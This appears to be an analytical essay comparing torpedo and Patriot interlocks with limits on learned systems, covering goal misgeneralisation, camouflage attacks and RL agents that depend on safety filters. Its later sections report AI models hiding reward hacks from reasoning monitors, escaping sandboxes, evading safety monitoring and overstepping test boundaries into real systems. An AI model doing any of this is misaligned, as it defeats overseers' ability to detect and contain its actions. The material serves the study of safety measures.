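Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after classifying it as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that campaign, so friendly aircraft were the targets in two of them. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot misclassified some of the objects it tracked. Hawley, who studied the shootdowns for the Army, writes that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and that operators' training did not cover it.

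The number of friendly aircraft made even a low error rate dangerous. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared 41,000 coalition flights with the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. Suppose a system catches all nine missiles and wrongly flags some share of the friendly flights:

| Friendly flights wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
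|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |

A system that correctly identifies 99.9 percent of friendly flights would still be wrong in four out of five alarms. An operator who trusted its alarms because of its overall accuracy would be trusting alarms that are usually false.

A time limit would not have saved the Tornado, because its crew flew home while the battery was on duty, but a limit on area might have. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. Like the Mark 24's depth ceiling, these corridors use an object's position in place of its identity. A corridor protects an aircraft only while it stays inside, and the enemy must not be able to use it too. The Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for its return, but the planners had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries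 were.

### What the designer no longer knows

After the Tornado was shot down, investigators could read Patriot's criteria, see that they were too broad and recommend narrower ones. The Allied engineers who built noisemakers had a harder time with the T5, because at first they had only prisoners' descriptions and guesses. Once they had captured torpedoes, they could measure the rule the T5 followed, which was to turn towards the side that sounded louder at around 27.5 kilohertz.

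Knowing the rule a weapon uses to choose targets also helps its designers protect friendly forces. The Mark 24's designers could choose to limit depth only because they knew what attracted the seeker.

The designers of a learned seeker know its training examples and its score, but not which feature of the examples it uses to identify a target. It could be the shape of a gun barrel, or the kind of field where most of the tanks were photographed. A depth ceiling would still work. But if the designers don't know which harmless objects will attract the seeker, they can't look for a measurable difference between those objects and real targets, so they can't choose a further limit to fit the seeker's defects.

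### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, a version of this problem in which a learned system remains competent in new conditions but pursues something other than the goal its designers intended.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent, a neural network that sees the screen and chooses the moves, starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. During training the coin was always at the right end, beside a wall. The levels differed in other ways, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

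The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which in training had earned the same points as going to the coin.

The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same experiment to distinguish this problem from goal misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. More careful scoring would not have helped, because pursuing either goal earned the same score on every training level.

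"Going right" was a guess about what the agent had learned, because it might have been heading for the wall. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. In a second game, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of the runs with a clear result, so colour had counted for more than shape, although training had never required a choice between the two.

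An agent like this is hard for an external limit to catch because nothing has broken. A jammed rudder makes a torpedo turn when it should run straight, and a gyro can detect the turn. The CoinRun agent moved just as skilfully when it was heading to the wrong place, so its movement showed no comparable sign of a fault.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. Both remedies depended on the researchers knowing that the coin's position was the problem, and they had caused that problem themselves by fixing the coin in one place.

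Newer work looks for a remedy that doesn't require this knowledge. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, first proved why ordinary training can fail. Let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the substitute goal call for different behaviour, and scale the score so that the most an agent can earn in a level is 1. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average, then whenever

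α ≤ ε,

training may stop with an agent that pursues the wrong goal. With 1 percent of levels telling the goals apart and a tolerance of 2 percent, the average score can't rule such an agent out. The theorem says only that this can happen. As the CoinRun result with 2 percent of coins moved suggests, real training often does better.

One alternative is to train the agent against an adversary that keeps choosing the levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary fills the training with levels in which ignoring the coin lowers its score. In theory, this removes goal misgeneralisation for every level the adversary can choose. In experiments, existing versions of the method reduced it but didn't always eliminate it.

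The method needs a simulator that can produce the revealing levels and a score that is correct in them. For a game, both are easy to provide. For a weapon, somebody would have to simulate friendly and enemy vehicles in every setting where the network might confuse them. The adversary can't choose a setting that the simulator leaves out.

It would also help if designers could predict from a system's training what goal it will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem by testing agents from over 100 training procedures, with those from each procedure tested in more than 250 new environments. According to the paper, comparatively little is known about how a sequence of training stages affects an agent's behavior in unfamiliar conditions.

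Robots that learn from camera images and written instructions make similar errors with physical objects. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot trained to pick up a bottle of salad dressing made the same grasping motion after the researchers took the bottle away. It also made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with random letters. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the object named in the instruction, but in nearly every run the robots still went for the original one.

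*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested ten such control programs, some of them variants of one another, on a task with a bowl. With the bowl where it had been in training, all ten succeeded in at least 90 percent of trials. When the researchers moved it 47.5 centimetres, eight never succeeded and the other two succeeded in 20 percent of trials. When they moved it only 26.5 centimetres, four programs still succeeded at least 80 percent of the time. Some designs therefore handle a moved target much better than others, but the scores with the bowl in its usual place barely predicted which ones.

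### Recognising vehicles in new conditions

Tests show that target recognition can be much less accurate in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones. For over 25 years researchers have compared recognition programs on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Modern networks score about 99 percent on it. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) argued that such scores do not reflect real conditions, because the images come from an idealised setting, and introduced a larger set with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene.

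In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) erased the vehicles from radar images in the MSTAR dataset. Given only a thin frame of ground around a blank square, the network still classified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The ground near each type of vehicle evidently differed enough to identify it.

Shaya then trained networks on the newer set's two simple scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones, with these results:

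| What the network saw | Correct in familiar scenes | Correct in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Guessing would score 2.5 percent. The background had helped the network in training, but in new scenes the network was more accurate without it. Even with only the vehicle in view, the network was wrong more than two-thirds of the time, so the background explains only part of the drop in accuracy.

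The network's errors were also hard to notice. In another experiment, Shaya trained a network on 30 types of vehicle from two heights and on ten other types from only one of them. When shown those ten from the other height, 45 degrees away, the network got 9 percent right and labeled 89.5 percent of the images as one of the 30 types it knew from that angle. An operator would have seen a system that performed well on most vehicle types at that angle and gave definite but usually wrong names to the rest.

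For this fault, Shaya suggests a remedy much like the old interlocks. The radar operator knows the viewing angle, so a simple rule can compare it with the angles in the training data and pass the image to a human analyst if the gap is too large. The rule uses no information from the network. But it is possible only because Shaya found that angle mattered and because angle is easy to measure, whereas no instrument measures how unfamiliar a field or a street is.

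Camouflage changes how the vehicle itself looks. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its mean average precision, a score out of 100 for both naming and locating vehicles, fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or special coverings. Most of the photographs were close-ups in which a person could plainly see a vehicle, so the hard part was telling similar types apart.

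The researchers then used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs, which raised the score to 69.9. The gain was useful and did not lower the score on uncamouflaged vehicles, but it depended on knowing which camouflage to expect. The generator drew foliage and netting well, and the scores for those rose by 20 and 14 points. It drew the special coverings badly, and the score for those fell from 75.4 to 70.9 until the researchers trained the generator on real examples.

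An enemy can design a disguise to fool a particular detector. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), altering the appearance of vehicles cut one detector's score from 99.5 percent to 38.2 percent. The 1943 noisemakers fooled the T5's hydrophones much as such a disguise fools a camera, but they were meant to create a false target rather than hide a real one.

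These figures don't measure how often a fielded weapon would attack the wrong object. The tests score different things, and confusing two types of enemy tank doesn't harm friendly forces. Some conditions mostly cause missed detections. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) found that bad weather mainly caused detectors to overlook drones, and seldom to report drones that weren't there. A weapon that overlooks its target hurts no one on its own side, but missed detections matter a great deal if the detector's job is to spot friends.

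### Adding a detector for friends

A second device could recognise friendly vehicles and block attacks on them. Unlike a depth limit, it would check whether the target is friendly, but if it learned to do so from data, it could make the same mistakes as the seeker.

Suppose the seeker takes 1 percent of friendly vehicles for enemies, and the safeguard fails to recognise 1 percent of friendly vehicles. A friendly vehicle is in danger only when both go wrong, and the probability of that is

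P(both wrong) = P(seeker wrong) × P(safeguard wrong, given that the seeker is wrong).

If the errors are independent, the second factor is still 1 percent and the product is 0.01 percent. If they aren't, it can be anything up to 1 percent. Out of 10,000 friendly vehicles, the seeker gets 100 wrong, and the outcome depends on how many of those 100 the safeguard also gets wrong:

| Safeguard's errors among the seeker's 100 | Friendly vehicles attacked | Rate |
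|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% |

In the last row the safeguard adds nothing, although a test of it alone would still show it to be 99 percent reliable.

The two devices don't have to share any parts for this to happen. It is enough that both find the same conditions hard. Say that 2 percent of encounters take place in fog, that each device errs 40 percent of the time in fog and 0.2 percent of the time otherwise, and that within each kind of weather their errors are independent. Each device is then wrong about 1 percent of the time overall, as before. The chance that both are wrong is

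0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002² ≈ 0.0032,

or 0.32 percent, which is 32 times the figure for full independence. In the fog itself it is 16 percent, or about one friendly vehicle in six.

How much the errors of real seekers and safeguards would overlap is unknown, but there is reason to expect a good deal. Shaya compared a network first trained on ordinary photographs with one first trained on about 180,000 radar images. Both could identify vehicles that had been erased from the images, using only the surrounding ground. The radar-trained network relied on the ground more, identifying 79.2 percent correctly on MSTAR against 73.3 percent for the other. In new scenes, the photograph-trained network was wrong on 77.2 percent of images and the radar-trained one on 83.2 percent. Those shares add up to 160.4 percent, so both must have been wrong on at least 60.4 percent of the same images. Many of those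 errors would be harmless confusions between two civilian trucks, but a safeguard that is wrong so often can't be relied on to correct a seeker in the same scene.

CoinRun is a smaller example. The agent was trained with a second network, the critic, which estimates how well the game is going. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values at the end of the level and that the presence of the coin made no clear difference. The agent and the critic had learned different errors, since the critic assigned high values to the wall and the agent ran through it. But neither responded to the coin, so the critic would not have worked as a safeguard against the agent leaving the coin behind.

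Designers can reduce the overlap by giving the safeguard different training data or, better, a different kind of sensor. A heat camera and a radar are unlikely to be fooled by the same patch of grass. Designers would still need to measure the overlap. To check a claimed joint error rate of 0.01 percent, they would have to run both devices together on tens of thousands of friendly vehicles in realistic conditions, and the conditions that matter most are the ones they didn't think to include. The Army's fuze reviewers, who treat software's chance of failure as close to 100 percent, would give a learned safeguard almost no credit.

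### Asking the target

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a battery or aircraft sends a coded radio challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically sends back the right reply. In the encrypted version, an enemy without the key can't produce that reply. The reply doesn't depend on the aircraft's appearance or background, so its errors should be unrelated to a learned seeker's. IFF also meets the conditions that made the torpedo interlocks trustworthy, because a technician can test it on its own and it can block a shot by itself.

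The Tornado had an IFF system, but it didn't help. The Ministry of Defence inquiry concluded that the system had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and that the cockpit might not have shown it. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted mode, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it, perhaps because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

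Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile included the absence of an IFF response, so the fault that removed the Tornado's protection also made the computer more likely to classify it as an enemy. A single failure defeated both the classifier and the safeguard, even though they were separate pieces of equipment, one on the ground and one in the air.

A designer could prevent that by keeping IFF out of the classification and using it only to block a shot. A correct reply is strong evidence of a friend, but silence is weak evidence of an enemy, because a friend with a dead transponder doesn't reply either. Ignoring silence does discard some evidence, and a battery crew under missile attack may want all the evidence they can get.

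The larger difficulty is that a friendly aircraft loses its protection when its transponder loses power. Sperry's torpedo throttle closed if the power was cut, so a failure made the weapon safe. IFF cannot fail safe in the same way, because enemies never reply and a battery that held its fire against silent aircraft would never fire. The best remedy is to find failures early. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, recommended that every aircraft exchange a challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning appear for every kind of IFF failure.

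The identification system that failed on the Tornado was unreliable more generally. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted mode "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that the share of aircraft positively identified "remains too low". The military has since developed a newer mode. According to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, the system combines transponder replies with other methods of identification, including some that need no cooperation from the target. If those methods use learned recognition, designers again face the question of shared errors, though a working transponder still protects a friend that the recogniser misidentifies.

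A mediocre transponder can be a better safeguard than a good second network. If the transponder fails on 5 percent of flights, for reasons unrelated to the seeker, it cuts the seeker's 1 percent error rate to 0.05 percent. A second network that is wrong only 1 percent of the time overall, but shares half the seeker's errors, cuts that rate to 0.5 percent.

A transponder protects only those who carry one and have the right codes. An air force can fit transponders to its own aircraft and share codes with its allies, but it can't equip every lorry and fishing boat in a war zone. An enemy could also send any open signal that was available to civilians. Limiting a weapon to certain types of target, as the Red Cross proposes, doesn't help civilians if the weapon mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher. Their protection depends on the seeker identifying targets correctly, or on people keeping the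 weapon away from places where civilians might be.

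## What happens when a system learns in the presence of the limit?

Below its depth ceiling, the Mark 24 torpedo chased a sound just as it would have without the ceiling. The seeker subtracted one loudness from another the same way whether or not the ceiling switch was connected. Designers could work out what the seeker would do, add a limit, and expect the rest of the torpedo to behave as before.

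If the limit is in place while a system is being trained, it affects which actions earn reward, and training shifts the system towards the actions that earn the most. The system may learn to stay inside the limit, but it may also come to depend on the limit to correct its mistakes, or find a way round it that the designers did not block.

### Blocking an action or charging for it

An interlock blocks an action, whereas a penalty leaves the action available and takes points off the system's score for using it. Suppose breaking a rule earns G extra points, the penalty is P points, and the scorer notices a fraction q of violations. Breaking the rule then pays on average whenever

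G > qP.

Suppose a system gains 10 points by breaking a rule, the penalty is 50 and the scorer detects one violation in ten. The average penalty is then 5 points per violation, so breaking the rule raises the system's average score. Increasing the penalty to 200 brings the average penalty to 20 points, and breaking the rule now lowers the score. But training also favours violations that are harder to detect. If the scorer catches only 4 percent of those, the average penalty falls to 8 points and breaking the rule raises the score again.

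An interlock removes the gain from a forbidden action, because the blocked action achieves nothing even if no one notices the attempt. This works only if the system can't disable the interlock. No rudder setting could arm a torpedo's warhead early, but a learned system with many possible actions may have one that disables its safeguard.

### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known example of this problem is a thought experiment that many news outlets reported as a real test. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a London conference in May 2023. According to PolitiFact, the drone in his story had to find and destroy missile sites, with a human making the final decision. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed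 the communication tower that carried the operator's orders, according to Aviacionline.

Nobody had run this simulation, though DroneXL (2023) and other outlets presented it as real. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* quotes an Air Force spokesperson who called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* reports that the colonel admitted he "mis-spoke", and that the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, said the thought experiment came from outside the military.

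The story is therefore no evidence of how trained drones behave, but it does show how a scoring rule can go wrong. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator would forbid attacks on two of them. The table gives the drone's score under three designs:

| What the drone does | It may fire unless told not to | Same, with a 50-point penalty for killing the operator | It may fire only when told to |
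|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Kills the operator first | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower first | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The penalty makes killing the operator a bad choice, but the drone can still reach 100 points by destroying the tower. Designers could penalize that too, but they would then have to think of every other way to silence the operator. In the last column, an interlock prevents the weapon from firing until it receives permission, so cutting the link only lowers the drone's score. The US Navy's nuclear torpedo worked the same way, since its warhead could explode only on a signal sent through the wire.

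Designers could also stop awarding points for forbidden sites, which would remove the reason to silence the operator. Even with the interlock, if the drone chooses what the operator sees, training could still reward it for making a forbidden site look like a permitted one.

A real agent could learn any of this only if its simulator let the drone hit the operator or the tower and still score points afterwards. The agent would also have to try one of those attacks during training, perhaps by chance.

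### Agents trained behind a safety filter

Experiments have shown that a controller trained with a runtime assurance filter running may never learn to be safe without it.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested this by training 880 agents. (The lead researcher is Nathaniel Hamilton, not the colonel.) They compared four kinds of filter: the switching and smallest-correction types, each with a safe set either worked out in advance or simulated at every step. The researchers also compared five ways of training:

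1. No filter and no penalty.
2. No filter, but a penalty for breaking a safety rule.
3. A filter and no penalty.
4. A filter, with a penalty whenever it intervened.
5. A filter, with the training data altered as if the agent itself had chosen the filter's corrections.

The agents had to keep a pendulum upright or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. A docking run began 100 to 150 metres from the other spacecraft and succeeded if the agent came within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres a second. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.5 metres a second at 150 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. The researchers trained ten agents for each combination they tried, then ran each finished agent 100 times, both with and without the filter.

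Asked whether agents come to depend on the filter, they answer "sometimes". These are the docking results for one learning algorithm, called PPO, with a backup-controller filter that simulated the recovery at every step:

| Task | Penalty when the filter intervened? | Success with the filter on | Success with it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
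| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In the first row, success fell by 58 percentage points when the researchers switched the filter off. The penalty reduced the drop in 2D but did not remove it. Pendulum agents trained either way succeeded every time, with or without the filter. The figures are averages, and some agents in the 2D rows had not become dependent on the filter. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the differences to the random seed, the number that sets the chance events in a training run. A designer who found one agent independent of the filter would therefore know little about whether the next one would be.

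The success rate can also hide an agent's dependence on the filter. In tests of a filter whose safe set the researchers had worked out in advance, PPO agents trained without a penalty docked in 2D 85 percent of the time with the filter on and 83 percent with it off. When it was on, the filter intervened on about 242 of the 349 steps in an average run. With it off, the same agents broke the speed limit on 155 of 230 steps, so they had learned to dock but not to keep to the limit. Agents trained with the penalty docked slightly more often and broke the limit about once in 700 steps.

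That penalty was only 0.001 points per step, compared with a reward of 1 point for docking, so 242 interventions would have subtracted about a quarter of a point. The penalty was probably enough because an agent could dock just as well while obeying the limit. Such a small penalty might have no effect where breaking a rule brings a large gain. The study did not test other penalty sizes.

Crediting agents with the filter's corrections usually worked badly with PPO. In the same 2D docking test, those agents never docked, and the filter intervened on almost every step. The researchers suggest that the constant interventions kept the agents from exploring alternatives.

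Training without a filter but with a penalty for breaking the rules was the most consistently effective method. This is practical in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, and engineers can then add the filter before the vehicle goes into service. For training on real machinery, the researchers recommend a filter with a penalty for each intervention. They also prefer filters that switch to a backup at the last moment, because these leave the agent more freedom to explore.

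If a controller learns to depend on the filter, the benefit of having two safeguards is lost. Suppose the filter fails on one run in 1,000, and a controller trained to be safe by itself breaks the limit on one run in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen on one run in 100,000. If the controller breaks the limit on nearly every run without the filter, both happen on about one run in 1,000, and the filter is the only real safeguard. By contrast, Sperry's addition of a second gyro to the torpedo did not make the steering gyro less accurate.

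Some engineers may accept dependence if the filter will always be on. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and it treats the filter as something the learned controller can use in service. When the researchers disabled the filter and its penalty, the controllers had to issue commands more often, and the average wait on one task fell from 0.308 seconds to 0.167. Both were disabled together, so the result doesn't separate their effects, and it is not a repeat of the 2022 test. In another experiment, with the wait fixed, the filter intervened on 80.6 percent of steps in a pendulum task, so the controller was hardly tested on its own.

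The 2022 study suggests a simple check for any vehicle trained behind a filter. Engineers can switch the filter off in simulation and count how often the controller breaks the limit and how often it completes the task.

### Penalising what a monitor reads

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check it for misconduct themselves or have another model do so. One kind is reward hacking, in which a model uses a shortcut to earn a good score without doing the task properly. One apparent remedy is to penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

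Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 percent less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

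If those signs rose in step with the number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A monitor that read only the reasoning would have recorded a 10 percent improvement while the real number of shortcuts grew by 25 percent. In the earlier formula, training had lowered q, the chance of being noticed.

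The rise in shortcuts may have been unrelated to the penalty, because models can get better at finding shortcuts as they train. There is stronger evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning.

An earlier OpenAI study, *CoT Monitoring*, found that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more reward hacking than watching only its actions and outputs. It also found that adding such a monitor to the training reward could produce more capable and better-behaved models under light training pressure. Google's run suggests that developers can't count on that benefit. This problem never arose with a torpedo's depth gauge, because nothing trained the torpedo to change the reading without changing its depth.

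The usual precaution is to keep the monitor out of the reward, though this takes care. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that some of its training runs had accidentally used a model's reasoning. When Anthropic later added a live monitor to its training environments, it adjusted it to avoid rewarding the model for evading the monitor.

Training can also reward a model for getting past limits, whereas no torpedo was ever trained to defeat its own depth switch. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating could earn reward. In simulated tests afterwards, the model tended to break out of the isolated computing environment meant to contain it and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of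 the company's public models.

Cheating may be becoming less common. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. How encouraging this is depends on whether the testers counted shortcuts by looking at what the models did or at what the models wrote.

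### A boundary that nobody measured

A software agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by running commands and using other programs. Its nearest equivalent to a position is the set of systems it can reach. It has no heading or depth, and physical distance barely limits it, since it may be able to reach a computer on another continent in a fraction of a second.

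In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. It announced three in July and the fourth on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic writes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that neither it nor the partner that built the tests knew about the open connection.

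The boundary was an assumption written into the instructions, and no device checked it. USS Tang's exploder had a similar flaw. Its designers assumed that a torpedo that had run 200 yards was 200 yards away, and nothing measured the actual distance. Both assumptions were usually true.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. That view has considerable merit, since the same partner had built all four tests. Anthropic initially judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure.

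In September Anthropic revised that judgement. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been too willing to cause harm to finish a task. It also said it should not have relied only on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. One model stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real, but when researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on.

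Better information would not reliably have stopped the others either. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A learned system has to interpret any reading it receives, whereas a closed connection works regardless of the interpretation.

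Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another set, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed one incident because that reasoning led a monitor to classify the systems as simulated. A bearing limit attached to a drifting steering gyro would have failed in much the same way.

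### Limits that still work on software

External limits are still useful for software agents. The network limit was missing in all four incidents, and Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. A blocked connection has most of the qualities of a good torpedo interlock. It stops traffic by itself, it is separate from the model, and an engineer can test it by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox.

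| Limit | What it checks | Can it block the action? | How to test it without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Where traffic is going | Yes | Try to connect to an outside address |
| Account permissions | Whether the account may use a file or system | Yes | Log in with the account and try |
| Live monitor | Whether an action looks like an escape or breaks the rules of the task | Yes, if it recognises the action | Replay recorded actions |
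| Written instruction | Nothing | No | It can't be tested this way |

Anthropic admits in its August account that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners who run such tests to block internet access by default and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It has also cut the number of accounts with standing access to its own sensitive systems and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

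Checking before every evaluation matters because one wrong setting affects every run that uses it. The July incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six came from the same test. Checking that test's connection before the first run could have prevented all four.

Anthropic also now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model is told it has no access and that is false, it may mistake a real system for part of the exercise. An instruction not to access the internet still applies if someone has left the connection open, but it works only if the model follows it, so it can't replace the network block.

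A capable agent can also look for flaws in the block itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a properly isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Engineers testing a torpedo's depth switch had to consider wear, bad assembly and sea water, but not a torpedo searching the switch for weaknesses. Anthropic therefore asks its partners to have the model try to escape before testing begins, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This finds only the flaws that the model can find at the time, and a later model may find more.

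An agent also can't be isolated if its task needs the internet. In a separate test that summer, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. Permissions can still limit what such an agent may do. If a company uses an agent to pay suppliers, the bank can cap each payment and refuse any account that isn't on an approved list. Neither check shows whether the supplier delivered the goods.
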